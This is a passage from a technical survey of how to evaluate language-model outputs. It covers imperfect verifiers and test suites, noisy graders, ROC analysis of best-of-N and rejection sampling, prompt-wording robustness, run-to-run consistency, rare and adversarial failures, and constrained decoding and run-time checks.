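Stroebl and colleagues measured the ceiling for code. Their imperfect verifier was the set of tests supplied with HumanEval and with MBPP, another benchmark of short Python tasks. They judged whether a program was correct using HumanEval+ and MBPP+, extended versions with many more tests. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task. The share of passing programs that were correct is the accuracy a model would reach with unlimited attempts.

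In one task, a function had to return the positive numbers in a list. A program written by CodeGen-6B, an early code model, also converted each number to an integer. It passed the original tests, which contained only integers, but it would turn 2.5 into 2. Another program, which had to sort number words such as "three one three", dropped the repeated words.

The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. For many of the weaker models, a program that passed the tests was less likely to be right than a single untested program from GPT-4o. If the same tests are used to select among its programs, such a model cannot match one call to GPT-4o, however many attempts it makes.

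Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, more than a tenth of the passing programs were wrong. The extended tests also had faults. The researchers removed 28 MBPP tasks on which every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones.

#### Newer evidence

Stroebl and colleagues presented their paper at the ICLR conference in 2026, but the models in it date from 2024 or earlier. Iyengar's later analysis reuses many of the same programs and adds 80,403 programs for contest problems, also written by 2024 models. It measures F, the share of wrong programs that pass. Across 17 models on HumanEval, F rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, one of the weakest, to 31% for GPT-4o.

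The two studies divide by different totals, so this result doesn't contradict the earlier one. A strong model's mistakes are subtle, so they often pass the test, but it makes few of them. If Vicuna-7B were right 10% of the time and GPT-4o 90%, then with the measured values of F, 88% of Vicuna's passing programs would be right, compared with 97% of GPT-4o's. A single untested GPT-4o program, at 90%, would still be more likely to be right than the program selected from unlimited Vicuna attempts, at 88%.

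A developer who switches to a stronger model should therefore measure the test's errors again. For reward models, Iyengar found that adjusting the pass mark for each generator removed the difference in F, but unit tests have no pass mark to adjust.

More recent measurements suggest that thorough tests can keep the ceiling high by accepting few wrong programs. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) took 216 bug fixes that had passed its tests but differed from the reference fix, and submitted them to LeetCode, which has larger hidden test suites. LeetCode rejected four, or 1.9%. With so few failures, the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 5%. The tests also came from programming contests, whose organisers design them to catch wrong solutions.

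*SWE-ABS* (2026) examines SWE-Bench, a benchmark of real bugs from open-source projects whose tests were written by each project's developers. Some of these tests never run the code that a fix changes, and others check it only superficially. *SWE-ABS* proposes generating tests for the neglected code, writing plausible but wrong fixes that still pass, and adding tests that reject them. This resembles collecting counterexamples in program synthesis, except that no solver can confirm that every wrong program has been ruled out.

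### How many attempts are worth making?

A wrong program that passes its tests can do more harm than no program. To account for this, Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and each wrong one that passed a value of −c. Returning nothing counted as zero, and so did the computation used.

With c = 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for each of the four models in the main comparison, all from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. When the cost was high enough, the best limit was zero.

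Programs that pass on later attempts are more likely to be wrong because tasks differ in difficulty, even though every attempt at a single task has the same odds. Easy tasks tend to pass early, so the tasks that remain are mostly hard, and on those a larger share of the passing programs are wrong.

Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on Llama 3.1 8B's results. In it, 58% of tasks are easy and the model gets them right 87% of the time, while the other 42% are hard and it gets them right 13% of the time. The tests pass every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These values imply the following:

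| Attempt | Easy tasks among those left | Programs passing on this attempt that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 84% |
| 2 | 17% | 58% |
| 3 | 3% | 42% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 38% |

An attempt is worth making only if the share of passing programs that are right exceeds c/(1 + c), where c is the harm from a wrong program divided by the benefit from a right one. If the harm and benefit are equal (c = 1), the threshold is 50% and the developer should stop after two attempts. With c = 4 the threshold is 80% and the developer should stop after one. With c = 10 it is 91%, so even the first attempt is not worthwhile.

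The best limit on attempts for a real application is uncertain, because the researchers had no data on how much harm bugs do in practice. The limit also varied between models for reasons they could not explain. For Code Llama, the share of wrong programs rose slowly with the number of attempts, so many more attempts were worthwhile when bugs did little harm. A developer can still use the pattern by recording how many attempts each program took and sending those that passed late to a reviewer.

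### Why a noisy grader can do worse than no grader

In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) measured how much accuracy is lost when a grader is unreliable. OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, answered 512 GSM8K questions 32 times each. Hou started with a perfect grader, which compared each final answer with the answer key, and then reversed a known share of its verdicts at random.

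| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single sample | 20.9% |
| Majority vote of 32 | 45.5% |
| Best of 32, perfect grader | 77.2% |
| Best of 32, 10% of verdicts reversed | 53.1% |
| Best of 32, 30% reversed | 28.7% |
| Best of 32, 50% reversed | 21.1% |
| Best of 32, grader checks only the format | 21.3% |

When 30% of the grader's verdicts were reversed, using it to choose a sample was still better than picking one at random, but much worse than taking a majority vote, which needs no grader.

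Hou's explanation is that selection depends on the very top of the ranking, where the candidates are closest together. This grader only passes or fails each answer, so a simpler explanation follows from the formula for the ceiling. If a share ε of verdicts is reversed, a right answer passes with probability 1 − ε and a wrong one with probability ε. A pass therefore multiplies the odds that an answer is right by (1 − ε)/ε, which is 9 for ε = 10% but only about 2.3 for ε = 30%.

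Suppose that 8 of the 32 samples give the right answer, and the other 24 are split evenly among six wrong answers. The odds that a random sample is right are 1 to 3. If the grader with 30% reversals passes it, the odds rise to 7 to 9, so the selected answer is right about 44% of the time. A majority vote always returns the right answer, which has eight votes to each wrong answer's four. The vote uses the agreement among right samples, whereas the grader judges each sample in isolation.

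The grader does better than the vote on harder questions, which is how it could beat the vote overall. If only one of the 32 samples is right and the wrong answers repeat, the vote fails, but the grader, with 10% of its verdicts reversed, still selects the right sample about 27% of the time.

A developer could also combine the two methods by taking a vote among only the samples that pass. In the example, the grader with 30% reversals would pass an average of 5.6 copies of the right answer and 1.2 of each wrong one, so the right answer would usually win.

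#### Graders that repeat their mistakes

That calculation works because Hou's reversals were random. Real graders often make the same mistake repeatedly, and different graders can share it. Iyengar studied the verdicts of eight language models on answers to MATH-500 and found that a third of the wrong answers were marked correct by at least six of them.

Extra verdicts raise the limit on the accuracy of selected answers only if they increase T/F, the ratio of the share of right answers that pass to the share of wrong answers that pass. Iyengar compared one verdict, from a judge picked at random, with the majority of nine such verdicts. On MATH-500, the majority passed more right answers (95.5%, up from 93.1%) but also more wrong ones (53.4%, up from 50.7%), and the accuracy of the selected answers barely changed. On GPQA, the majority passed more right answers and fewer wrong ones, and raised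 accuracy by 4.8 percentage points when there were 64 samples to choose from.

#### Right answers that the grader throws away

Filtering can also do worse than accepting a single sample unchecked. Iyengar examined an agent that fixes SWE-Bench bugs, with a language model scoring each fix. When the agent had only one attempt, discarding every fix that scored below 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the filter rejected some correct fixes and the agent could not try again. This measure counts returning nothing as a failure, though, so a developer who considers a wrong fix worse than no fix might still want the filter.

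The risk is greater when a verifier scores unfinished work. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* tested searches in which a learned verifier selected which partial solutions to continue. The search beat plain repeated sampling with few samples but fell behind with many, partly because the verifier sometimes discarded every path that could have led to a right answer. The models had about 7 billion parameters, so newer verifiers may make this mistake less often.

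### The trade-off between true and false acceptances

Many verifiers give a score instead of a pass or fail, and the developer chooses the threshold for passing. Raising the threshold rejects more wrong samples but also more right ones. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting T against F for every threshold. As the threshold rises, the curve runs from the top right corner, where every sample passes, to the bottom left, where almost none do.

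Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *ROC-n-reroll* that, for a given question, the accuracy of rejection sampling and best-of-N depends only on how often the model is right and on the verifier's ROC curve. The table shows an invented verifier for a model that is right 20% of the time.

| Threshold | Right samples that pass (T) | Wrong samples that pass (F) | Accuracy | Average draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
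| None | 100% | 100% | 20% | 1 |
| Lenient | 95% | 50% | 32% | 1.7 |
| Medium | 80% | 20% | 50% | 3.1 |
| Strict | 40% | 4% | 71% | 8.9 |
| Very strict | 10% | 1% | 71% | 36 |

The last step quadruples the number of draws without improving accuracy, because T and F fall by the same factor. As the threshold rises, T/F approaches the slope of the curve at its bottom left corner. If that slope is r, accuracy approaches

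rs / (rs + 1 − s).

Here r is 10 and s is 0.2, so the limit is 71%. Best-of-N approaches the same limit as N grows, because it increasingly returns samples from the top of the score range. Accuracy can reach 100% only if the slope becomes infinite, for example when some threshold passes right samples and no wrong ones.

The slope also explains over-optimisation. In the example of polished but wrong arguments, the highest-scoring samples were all wrong. The strictest threshold passes some wrong samples and no right ones, so the curve starts out flat and accuracy falls towards zero as N grows. Dorner and colleagues prove that when answers are simply right or wrong, extra samples can make best-of-N worse only if the ROC curve is not concave, meaning it gets steeper somewhere as F increases.

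For concave curves, rejection sampling is provably at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of draws. But the number of draws in any one run is unpredictable, and rejection sampling is harder to run in parallel, so a developer who needs an answer within a fixed time may still prefer best-of-N.

#### Why small trials do not predict large ones

Suppose a second verifier matches the one in the table at every threshold except the strictest, where it passes 0.1% of wrong samples instead of 1%. Its accuracy at that threshold is 96%, compared with 71% for the first. A developer who tried only the lenient and medium thresholds could not tell the two verifiers apart.

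Dorner and colleagues prove that, whatever accuracy a developer observes with a few samples, accuracy would eventually rise to 100% with one verifier consistent with those results and fall to zero with another as the number of samples grows. If the verifier's ROC curve is concave, accuracy cannot fall, but it may stop improving.

They also tested the theory with Qwen3 and Llama models. They collected 1,000 answers to each of a few questions and used the estimated ROC curves to predict the accuracy of both methods. The predictions were close. On all of GSM8K, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B were equally good at verifying a smaller model's answers when there were few samples, but a gap opened between them as the number of samples grew.

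Measuring the important, high-scoring end of the curve requires many labelled samples, because few samples score that high. The curve also differs between questions, so an average curve can give a misleading prediction for a hard question, where the ceiling is likely to be lowest.

### Checking parts of an answer

Software or a person can often check some of the claims in an answer even when no test can judge the whole answer. In a summary of a tenant's complaint, for example, they might check whether the tenant reported the leak in March.

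Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-Evidence*, use such checks to choose among a fixed set of samples. Their method works as follows:

1. It ranks the candidates by how often each answer occurs, as in a majority vote.
2. It lists the claims that can be checked and records which candidates assert each claim, deny it or do not mention it.
3. It estimates how much each check would improve the final choice, relative to its cost, and runs the best one.
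4. It raises the scores of candidates that agree with the result and lowers those that contradict it. It then repeats the process until the budget runs out or no check seems worthwhile.

One check can affect many candidates at once. Suppose eight summaries cover every combination of three yes/no facts. Three checks are enough to identify the accurate summary, whereas testing the summaries one at a time could take seven tests. With 64 candidates and six facts, six checks replace up to 63 tests. This is the best case, since real candidates rarely cover every combination and real checks make mistakes. A check is useless if all the leading candidates agree on the fact it tests, because the result cannot change which one wins.

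The researchers tested the method on four sets of questions about medical images. One Qwen3 model generated 16 candidate answers per question, and a larger one ran the checks. The method beat a majority vote by only 0.26 to 0.58 percentage points, and on two of the four sets the gain was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers also set the weight of each type of check using the same data they used to measure accuracy, which may have inflated the results.

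Unreliable checks were one reason for the small gains. The larger model's checks of individual claims scored between 0.50 and 0.54, on a scale where 0.5 means a check cannot separate right candidates from wrong ones. Its judgements of whole answers scored 0.61 to 0.72. So splitting an answer into claims does not help if the verifier is worse at judging the parts than the whole.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, any set of checks can improve the average quality of the selected answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, by at most √(I/2). Here I is the mutual information between the check results and the candidates' quality, which measures how much the results add to what was already known about that quality. If I is 0.02 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of information), the improvement is at most 0.1, or ten percentage points of accuracy when answers are either right or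 wrong.

Even a perfect check can only choose among the answers the model produced. On the hardest of the four sets, the majority vote was wrong on 1,333 of 2,000 questions, and for 706 of those, none of the 16 candidates was right.

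## What can robustness evaluation show, and what does it miss?

Voting, scoring and filtering each choose an output for one input. To find out how a prompt program performs across all the inputs it will face, developers run it on many of them and count how often it is right. In robustness evaluation, they also change the wording and repeat each run.

Suppose a developer writes the phone-number instruction in five ways, tests each version on the same 200 strings and runs every combination four times, for a total of 4,000 answers. The share of correct answers for each version estimates its performance, θ. Differences between the five shares show how much the wording matters, and differences between the four runs of one version on one string show how consistent the program is.

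Rewording an instruction creates a new prompt program, so a developer can try several and ship the best one. But the developer doesn't control how users word their inputs. If a program answers a question correctly in one phrasing but not in another, some users will get wrong answers.

### From one prompt per task to many

Robustness evaluation grew out of large general benchmarks. BIG-bench, from 2022, collected datasets that mostly measured accuracy. Later that year, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues introduced HELM in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*. HELM tested 30 models in 42 scenarios under the same conditions, and measured robustness as the worst-case accuracy over a set of small changes to the input, such as typos. By this measure, the score of a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia fell from 72.6% to 38.9% on questions about stories.

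Both benchmarks used a single instruction for each task. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested how much the choice of instruction matters. They collected about 5,000 instructions, most of them written by a language model and checked by a person, for 39 tasks and tried them on 20 models. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered one small model's performance by 28% on average and raised a larger version's by 46%. On one task, a model ranked first out of 11 under one instruction and ninth under another with the same meaning.

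Mizrahi and colleagues recommend matching the measure to its use. A company that builds models may care about average performance over many instructions, while a developer with one application can compare how well each model performs with its best instruction.

Single scores are still the norm in 2026. Kelly and colleagues note that few benchmarks for leading models measure consistency across repeated runs or close variants of a question; their own benchmark measures both. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) adds typos, stray characters and other small changes to existing benchmarks. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) rewords each problem about 20 times. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) by repeating tasks, rewording them and simulating faults.

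### How much does wording matter?

Some of the measured prompt sensitivity comes from rigid grading, which can count a right answer as wrong because of its format. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. On one set of science questions, a common automatic scoring method gave Gemma-2, a small Google model, accuracies from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a second model judged whether each answer matched the right one in meaning, the standard deviation fell to half a percentage point.

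For a prompt program, though, format can matter in its own right, because other software often has to read the output. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes a cybersecurity benchmark whose instruction included a placeholder to show the answer format. Four of ten models mostly returned nothing, copied the placeholder or continued the instruction. All four gave valid answers once the placeholder was removed. In another case, the grading code took the first option letter in a model's explanation as its answer, which left the model 48 percentage points behind its peers. A product that read outputs this way would fail its users even if the model's answers were right.

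Romanou and colleagues found that small changes to the input still affected leading models from 2025. The table shows the largest drop in accuracy within each type of change, in percentage points, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Extra characters before and after the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
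| Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrases | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

The models had to answer with just a letter, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might do better in normal use. The results may also understate the harm from paraphrasing, because a language model wrote the paraphrases. Romanou and colleagues suggest that the model's rewording could have made the questions easier by standardising their language.

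The effect of changing the prompt varies widely in results for other recent models. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. Adding an expert persona or a strict answer format changed the accuracy of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 by less than two percentage points. But in *Confidently Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.4 answered yes on a legal classification task 98.7% of the time when the prompt included worked examples, and 45.5% of the time with a simpler prompt. The correct answer was yes in about 50% of cases.

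Open-ended tasks can be sensitive to wording too. *AlienBench* (2026) asked models in six different wordings to imagine a creature, then scored the creatures' novelty. Across the wordings, Claude Opus 5.5's average ranged from 3.8 to 6.6 and GPT-6 Astra's from 2.1 to 5.1. Claude scored higher under four wordings and GPT-6 Astra under the other two. Each average comes from only ten responses, so some of the variation is chance.

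A change in ranking can reflect only a small change in performance. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compared 15 models under three prompts. Some models moved by up to ten places, mainly because those in the middle had almost equal scores. The best and worst groups stayed apart under every prompt.

When a language model grades the outputs, the grading prompt is another source of variation. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that no wording of the judge's instructions was best on every dataset. The practical effect was small, since the default wording's correlation with human ratings was within 0.02 of every alternative's.

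### What a stable average can hide

Suppose a developer tests two prompt programs on ten inputs, with ten wordings of each input. Program A gets the same nine inputs right under every wording and always gets the tenth wrong. Program B also gets nine inputs right under each wording, but misses a different one each time. Both programs score 90% under every wording, so neither the average nor the spread between wordings distinguishes them. Yet A is dependable on nine inputs, while B has no input that it gets right under all ten wordings.

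Hua and colleagues found something similar when people checked the answers to 300 questions under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, some templates led to a right answer and others to a wrong one. Average accuracy can stay almost the same because gains on some questions cancel out losses on others. So the claim that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of grading holds for average scores, but not for individual answers.

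Romanou and colleagues use a formula that separates the two patterns. If s is the share of wordings under which a program gets a particular input right, the variance of its right and wrong results is

Var(s) + E[s(1 − s)],

where Var and E are the variance and average over inputs. Var(s) measures how much the inputs differ in difficulty, and E[s(1 − s)] measures how often the wording changes the result. The total is 0.09 for both A and B, but for A it all comes from Var(s) and for B it all comes from E[s(1 − s)].

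In their experiments, changes to the prompt accounted for about half of the variance for most open models and more than a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. They ran each version only once, so these shares include any ordinary variation between runs.

Thakur and colleagues counted how many problems a model gets right under every rewording. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, solved 93.4% of GSM8K problems in their original wording. It solved 99.2% under at least one wording but only 38.2% under all of them.

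The 38.2% comes from requiring success on many versions at once, so it does not mean that a bad choice of wording would give Phi-4 that score on the benchmark. A model that got each of 20 versions right 95% of the time, independently, would get all 20 right only 36% of the time.

Some of the rewordings may also have changed the problem. Language models wrote them and checked that the answer stayed the same, but the researchers did not compare those checks with human judgement. In the main experiment, models failed at least one rewording of 46% of the problems, on average, after solving the original. When other models did the writing, checking and grading, the figure was 34% to 36%.

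### Right once and right every time

To measure consistency within their groups of four variants, Kelly and colleagues ran each variant six times and calculated the chance that four runs picked at random from the six would all be right. If five of the six runs are right, a single pick has an 83% chance of being right, but four picks have only a one-in-three chance of all being right. Multiplying the chances for the four variants gives the probability that all 16 picked runs are right.

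| Model | Right on one run | Right on all 16 runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single run but averaged 86% on all 16. Across the 18 models tested, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six runs, and the rest from questions it got right on some runs and wrong on others.

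The score for a single run does not determine the score for all 16. If each of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs independently had a 2.2% chance of failing, it would get all 16 right only 70% of the time. Its actual score was 92.4% because its failures were concentrated on a few questions.

More reasoning made models more consistent, mainly on text tasks. For Gemini 4 Carbon, raising the reasoning effort from low to high increased the score for all 16 runs from 55% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones.

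There is no comparable human score. Four people tried one question from each group and were right 91% of the time, but they answered each question only once and did not see its variants.

Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency on longer tasks. They ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each of 165 general assistant tasks and 26 simulated customer service tasks. If a model succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². This is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five.

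Accuracy rose considerably over the period, but an overall reliability score, which combined consistency, robustness and how well models predicted their own success, improved only slightly. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. High consistency alone isn't a reason to prefer a model, since a model that fails every time also gets a perfect consistency score.

### Why repeats add little to an average

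Repeated runs show how consistent a program is but do little to improve an estimate of its average performance. Bay and Yearick explain this with a formula from survey research. Interviewing ten members of one household is less informative than interviewing ten strangers, because people who live together tend to be alike. Repeated answers to one question are also alike, because a question that is easy on one run is easy on the next.

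Suppose a test has M questions drawn at random from the task, and the developer takes n samples for each. Let s now be the probability that a sample for a given question is right, so that θ is the average of s. The variance of the measured accuracy is

(Var(s) + E[s(1 − s)]/n) / M.

Extra samples reduce only the part that contains n. Var(s) reflects the chance that the test includes unusually easy or hard questions, and only more questions can reduce it.

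Let ρ be the share of the variance in single results that comes from differences between questions, or Var(s)/(θ(1 − θ)). The effective number of samples per question is then

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

This is the number of results from separate questions that would be as informative as n samples of one question. It cannot exceed 1/ρ, however large n is. At ρ = 0.1, a thousand samples of one question are about as informative as one result from each of ten questions. Bay and Yearick measured ρ at 0.41 to 0.61 for two Llama 3 models on GSM8K and MATH. At those values, a thousand samples are about as informative as one result from each of two questions.

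For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, θ was about 77% and ρ was 0.47. With 100 questions and one sample each, the standard error of the measured accuracy would be 4.2 percentage points. Taking 10,000 samples of each question would reduce it to 2.9 points but would require a million model calls. Using 200 questions with one sample each would give a standard error of 3.0 points.

Repeats are worth even less for a more consistent model. The scores that Kelly and colleagues report for GPT-6.2 Astra imply that ρ is at least 0.8 on their questions, so any number of repeats would be worth at most 1.25 independent samples.

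The formula applies when the questions are a sample from a wider task. If a program will face only the 100 questions in the test, repeats do make the average more precise. The formula also does not limit majority voting, whose maximum accuracy depends on whether the model's most common answer is right.

### Failures that averages miss

#### Inputs unlike the test set

Suppose the phone-number prompt is right on 99% of domestic numbers and 60% of foreign ones. If foreign numbers make up 5% of the test set, the prompt scores 97%. If the company expands abroad and half its inputs are foreign numbers, accuracy falls to about 80%. More tests on the old mix would only have confirmed the 97%. Reporting the two groups separately would have exposed the weakness, but the developer would have had to think of that division in advance.

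Human intuition is a poor guide to which inputs need separate tests. Kelly and colleagues found that people were least accurate on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects in pictures was among the easiest tasks for people and the hardest for models.

#### Rare failures

An average gives a trivial mistake the same weight as a disaster. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) says that most failures of AI agents are harmless but some are catastrophic. Suppose that 1% of runs fail, and that one in 1,000 of those failures does 10,000 times as much harm as each of the others. These severe failures account for 91% of the expected harm but occur only once in 100,000 runs. A test of 300 runs has a 0.3% chance of including one. By the 3/n rule, ruling out a rate that high would take about 300,000 runs without a severe failure.

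Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could otherwise get a good average.

#### Inputs chosen by an adversary

Random tests show how often a program fails when nobody is trying to make it fail, but an adversary can choose the inputs on which it does worst. A program that fails on only one input in a million does very well on average, but anyone who knows that input can make it fail every time.

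A program's reliability against an adversary depends on its lowest probability of success on any input it accepts, not its average over inputs. More random tests make the estimate of the average more precise, but they may never include the worst input or anything similar. An adversary can also keep trying. If an input makes the program fail 1% of the time, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure.

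The "worst-case" scores in HELM and *The Wording Effect* cover only the changes the researchers tried, so they do not bound performance on other inputs. Rabanser and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks from their study. Bounding the worst case requires an argument that covers every allowed input, which is the aim of certified robustness.

### The case for testing

Testing a hosted prompt program measures the system that people will use, including the provider's current model, the settings and the code that reads the output. The placeholder in the cybersecurity benchmark caused a fault that a few test runs exposed but a proof about the grading code alone would have missed.

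Testing also doesn't need a formal specification. A person can read 50 summaries of complaints and mark the unfair ones without writing a definition of fairness. Two readers may disagree about some summaries, but their disagreements show the developer where the instruction is unclear.

Many uses tolerate errors, and for these the developer may need only an average. Zheng and colleagues point out that a prompt that works 80% of the time can still be valuable when little depends on each answer. At that success rate, running the prompt once on each of 200 fresh inputs estimates θ to within about six percentage points, with 95% confidence.

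How much reliability a program needs depends on what happens to its output. Rabanser and colleagues note that coding assistants became widely used despite their errors because programmers review the code before it takes effect. They argue that an agent with a 90% success rate could be useful as an assistant but unacceptable if it acts without supervision.

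## Which properties of a prompt program can be guaranteed?

A test estimates how often a prompt program is right. Ordinary code can enforce some narrower properties on every run, and theorems can bound how often some others fail.

| Method | What holds | Condition | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained decoding | The output fits a grammar or type | The model finishes the output | The content |
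| Run-time check | Every released output passes the check | The check matches the requirement exactly | Anything the check does not cover |
| Code that reasons over extracted facts | The conclusion follows from the facts | The code is correct | The facts |
| Conformal prediction | A set of answers contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% | Future inputs resemble the calibration inputs | Any single answer |
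| Randomised smoothing | The answer survives small edits to the input | The edits are of a permitted kind | The answer itself |

### Constrained decoding

In constrained decoding, software checks before each step which tokens could still lead to a valid output and sets the probability of all others to zero. If the phone-number prompt must return yes or no, the model can't begin with "It" or "Sure". If the output must be JSON, a common format for passing data between programs, the model can't put a word where the format requires a number.

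This works for every input and every model. Even a model with random weights would produce valid JSON, as long as it finished before reaching a length or time limit.

Blocking tokens can also change the answer. Suppose that, given a malformed phone number, a model would write "It is not valid" 60% of the time, "yes" 25% of the time and "no" 15% of the time. The model would then reject the number 75% of the time. If software allows only "yes" and "no", their probabilities rescale to 62.5% and 37.5%, so the program usually accepts the number.

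### Typed prompt languages

*IMPROMPT* (Wu, Yang and Murali, 2026) describes Imprompt, a small programming language with built-in constrained decoding. Its programs mix instructions to a model with ordinary variables, conditions and loops. A developer can give a model's reply a type, which limits the reply to certain strings. The type Bool, for instance, allows only "true" and "false".

One of their programs assesses whether a use of copyrighted material counts as fair use. It first asks the model whether the new work is highly transformative, and the reply has type Bool. If the reply is true, the program asks whether the commercial harm is negligible and prints "Likely Fair Use" or "Borderline Case" depending on the reply. If the work is not transformative, it asks whether the purpose is clearly parody or critique. If that reply is false, it prints an explanation generated by the model.

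Imprompt has two ways to run such a program:

- The baseline strategy turns the whole program into one prompt. It also computes a single rule that covers everything the program could print, and constrains the model's output to fit it.
- The stepwise strategy calls the model once for each question and constrains each reply to its type. Ordinary code stores the replies and chooses the branches.

Wu and colleagues prove that any string a program produces under the baseline strategy fits the computed rule. For the fair-use program, this guarantees nothing, because one branch prints free text and so the rule has to allow every string. The stepwise strategy gives a stronger guarantee here, because the code prints "Likely Fair Use" only if the model has returned true for both questions.

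Those answers can still be false. If the model classifies a photocopied chapter as highly transformative and its commercial harm as negligible, every output has the right type and the program prints "Likely Fair Use". A type can also exclude every sensible answer. Wu and colleagues give the example of asking what day of the week it is and requiring a Bool. The language accepts this program, and the model must output "true" or "false".

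They tested both strategies on 276 yes/no questions about American tax law, using three small models from 2024. Every run of the typed programs returned a result. The table shows how many answers were right.

| Model | Plain prompt | Baseline | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 48.6% | 50.0% | 51.4% |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 49.3% | 54.3% | 59.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2% | 53.3% | 58.3% |

A coin would get about 50%. Types therefore made the output reliable in form while the content remained close to guesswork.

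The gap was wider on a task that asked models to wrap the sentences of a paragraph in HTML tags. With the baseline strategy, every run completed under the required grammar, but a judge model accepted none of the three models' outputs. With a plain prompt, Gemma got 78% right. However, removing the constraints from the baseline strategy lowered accuracy in most cases, so the constraints were not generally harmful.

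### Valid outputs with wrong content

Larger and newer models show the same gap between form and content. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula et al., 2026) tested 21 models on extracting facts from documents as JSON. GPT-5.4 followed the required structure in 99.3% of its responses, but only 79.8% of its values were correct, and only 46.9% of its responses were entirely correct. In one structurally valid output, the source's "country music artist" became "American country music artist", although the source did not support the added word.

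The scoring was strict, so some of the apparent errors would be harmless in practice. An answer of "United States" counted as wrong if the key had "American", and so did a list in the wrong order. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) uses a more lenient comparison that ignores case and punctuation, so "TechCorp Inc." matches "TechCorp Inc".

Forcing a valid format can hide errors, because broken JSON stops the software that reads it, while the same software accepts a wrong answer in valid JSON. In experiments with small models, *The Constraint Tax* (2026) reports that constrained decoding raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%. The share with the right answer fell from 19.7% to 11.0%, and the share that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. The share that were both valid and right barely changed, because many of the right answers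 produced without the constraint were in broken JSON.

A format constraint helps little when a model already gets the format right. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured this on tool calls, in which a model names a function and its arguments. The Llama and Mistral models tested already produced a valid format every time, and adding a constraint changed their accuracy by 0.0 percentage points. For Qwen3-8B, the constraint raised valid outputs by 15.5 points and accuracy by 5.5 points.

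### Requirements that code can check

A run-time check examines a finished output before anyone receives it. The check can be any code, so it can do things a grammar cannot, such as look up an order in a database. If the output fails, the software can sample another or report an error, so every output it releases has passed the check.

Passing a check guarantees that a requirement is met only if the check tests exactly that requirement. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes a system that splits an instruction into yes/no requirements and asks a model to write code for those that code can check. The prompt forbids approximations and tells the model to defer to a human expert in 95% of cases. For example, the model should defer when asked whether a course outline includes two mid-term exams and a final, because an outline can express this in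 many ways. To check whether a text contains any Arabic, it should write code that looks for characters in the Arabic ranges of Unicode.

Even the check in the Arabic example is exact only if the instruction refers to the script rather than the language, and someone has to decide whether it does. The code checks for Arabic characters, so it would accept a sentence in Persian or Urdu, which use the same script.

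The system uses these checks to train a model, so they don't guarantee anything about its outputs. It scores a passed check as 100 and a failed one as 0, then averages the result with a judge model's score, so an output that fails an exact check can still get up to 50 on that requirement. A developer who wants a guarantee has to release only outputs that pass the check.

Suppose a shop uses this prompt: "Write a polite reply of at most 80 words to this customer. Give the order number and the new delivery date. Quote the customer's complaint once. Apologise, and do not promise compensation." Its requirements divide as follows:

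| Requirement | Exact check? | How code could check it, or why it can't |
|---|---|---|
| At most 80 words | Yes | Count them, once the developer has defined a word |
| Contains the order number | Yes | Search for the number in the shop's records |
| Contains the delivery date | Yes, if the prompt fixes a date format | Search for the date in that format |
| The quotation is accurate | Yes | Search for the quoted words in the customer's message |
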